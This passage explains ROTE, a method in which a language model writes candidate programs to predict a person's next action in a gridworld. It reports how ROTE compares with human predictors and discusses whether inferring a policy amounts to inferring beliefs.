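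A system called ROTE takes a short record of someone's behaviour and has a language model write many short programs that could have produced it. ROTE gives each program a probability based on how well it fits the behaviour, then combines the programs' predictions of the next move. It allows for a small chance that the person does something else. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024, wrote the programs.

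The researchers tested ROTE on people moving around a grid of squares with coloured blocks. Given 20 moves, it predicted the next one about as well as other people did, and better than a method that inferred goals and beliefs. When the researchers gave it a scripted character's moves in one grid and then moved the character to another, ROTE predicted less accurately than before but still better than the other methods.

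In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, ROTE infers only a policy. Jha and colleagues suggest that this might amount to inferring beliefs if beliefs are just tendencies to act in certain ways, but they say the idea needs more research. Their results support the shopkeeper's approach for routine behaviour, even when the routine is more complicated than a tally.

ROTE did better than people at predicting simple patterns, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down, but people were much better at predicting someone who was patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks into a corner. More capable models might close this gap by writing better programs. For the woman, a program might predict that she enters the shop on four evenings out of five if it is open. If the shop closed for repairs, that program would not predict that she would go to the petrol station.
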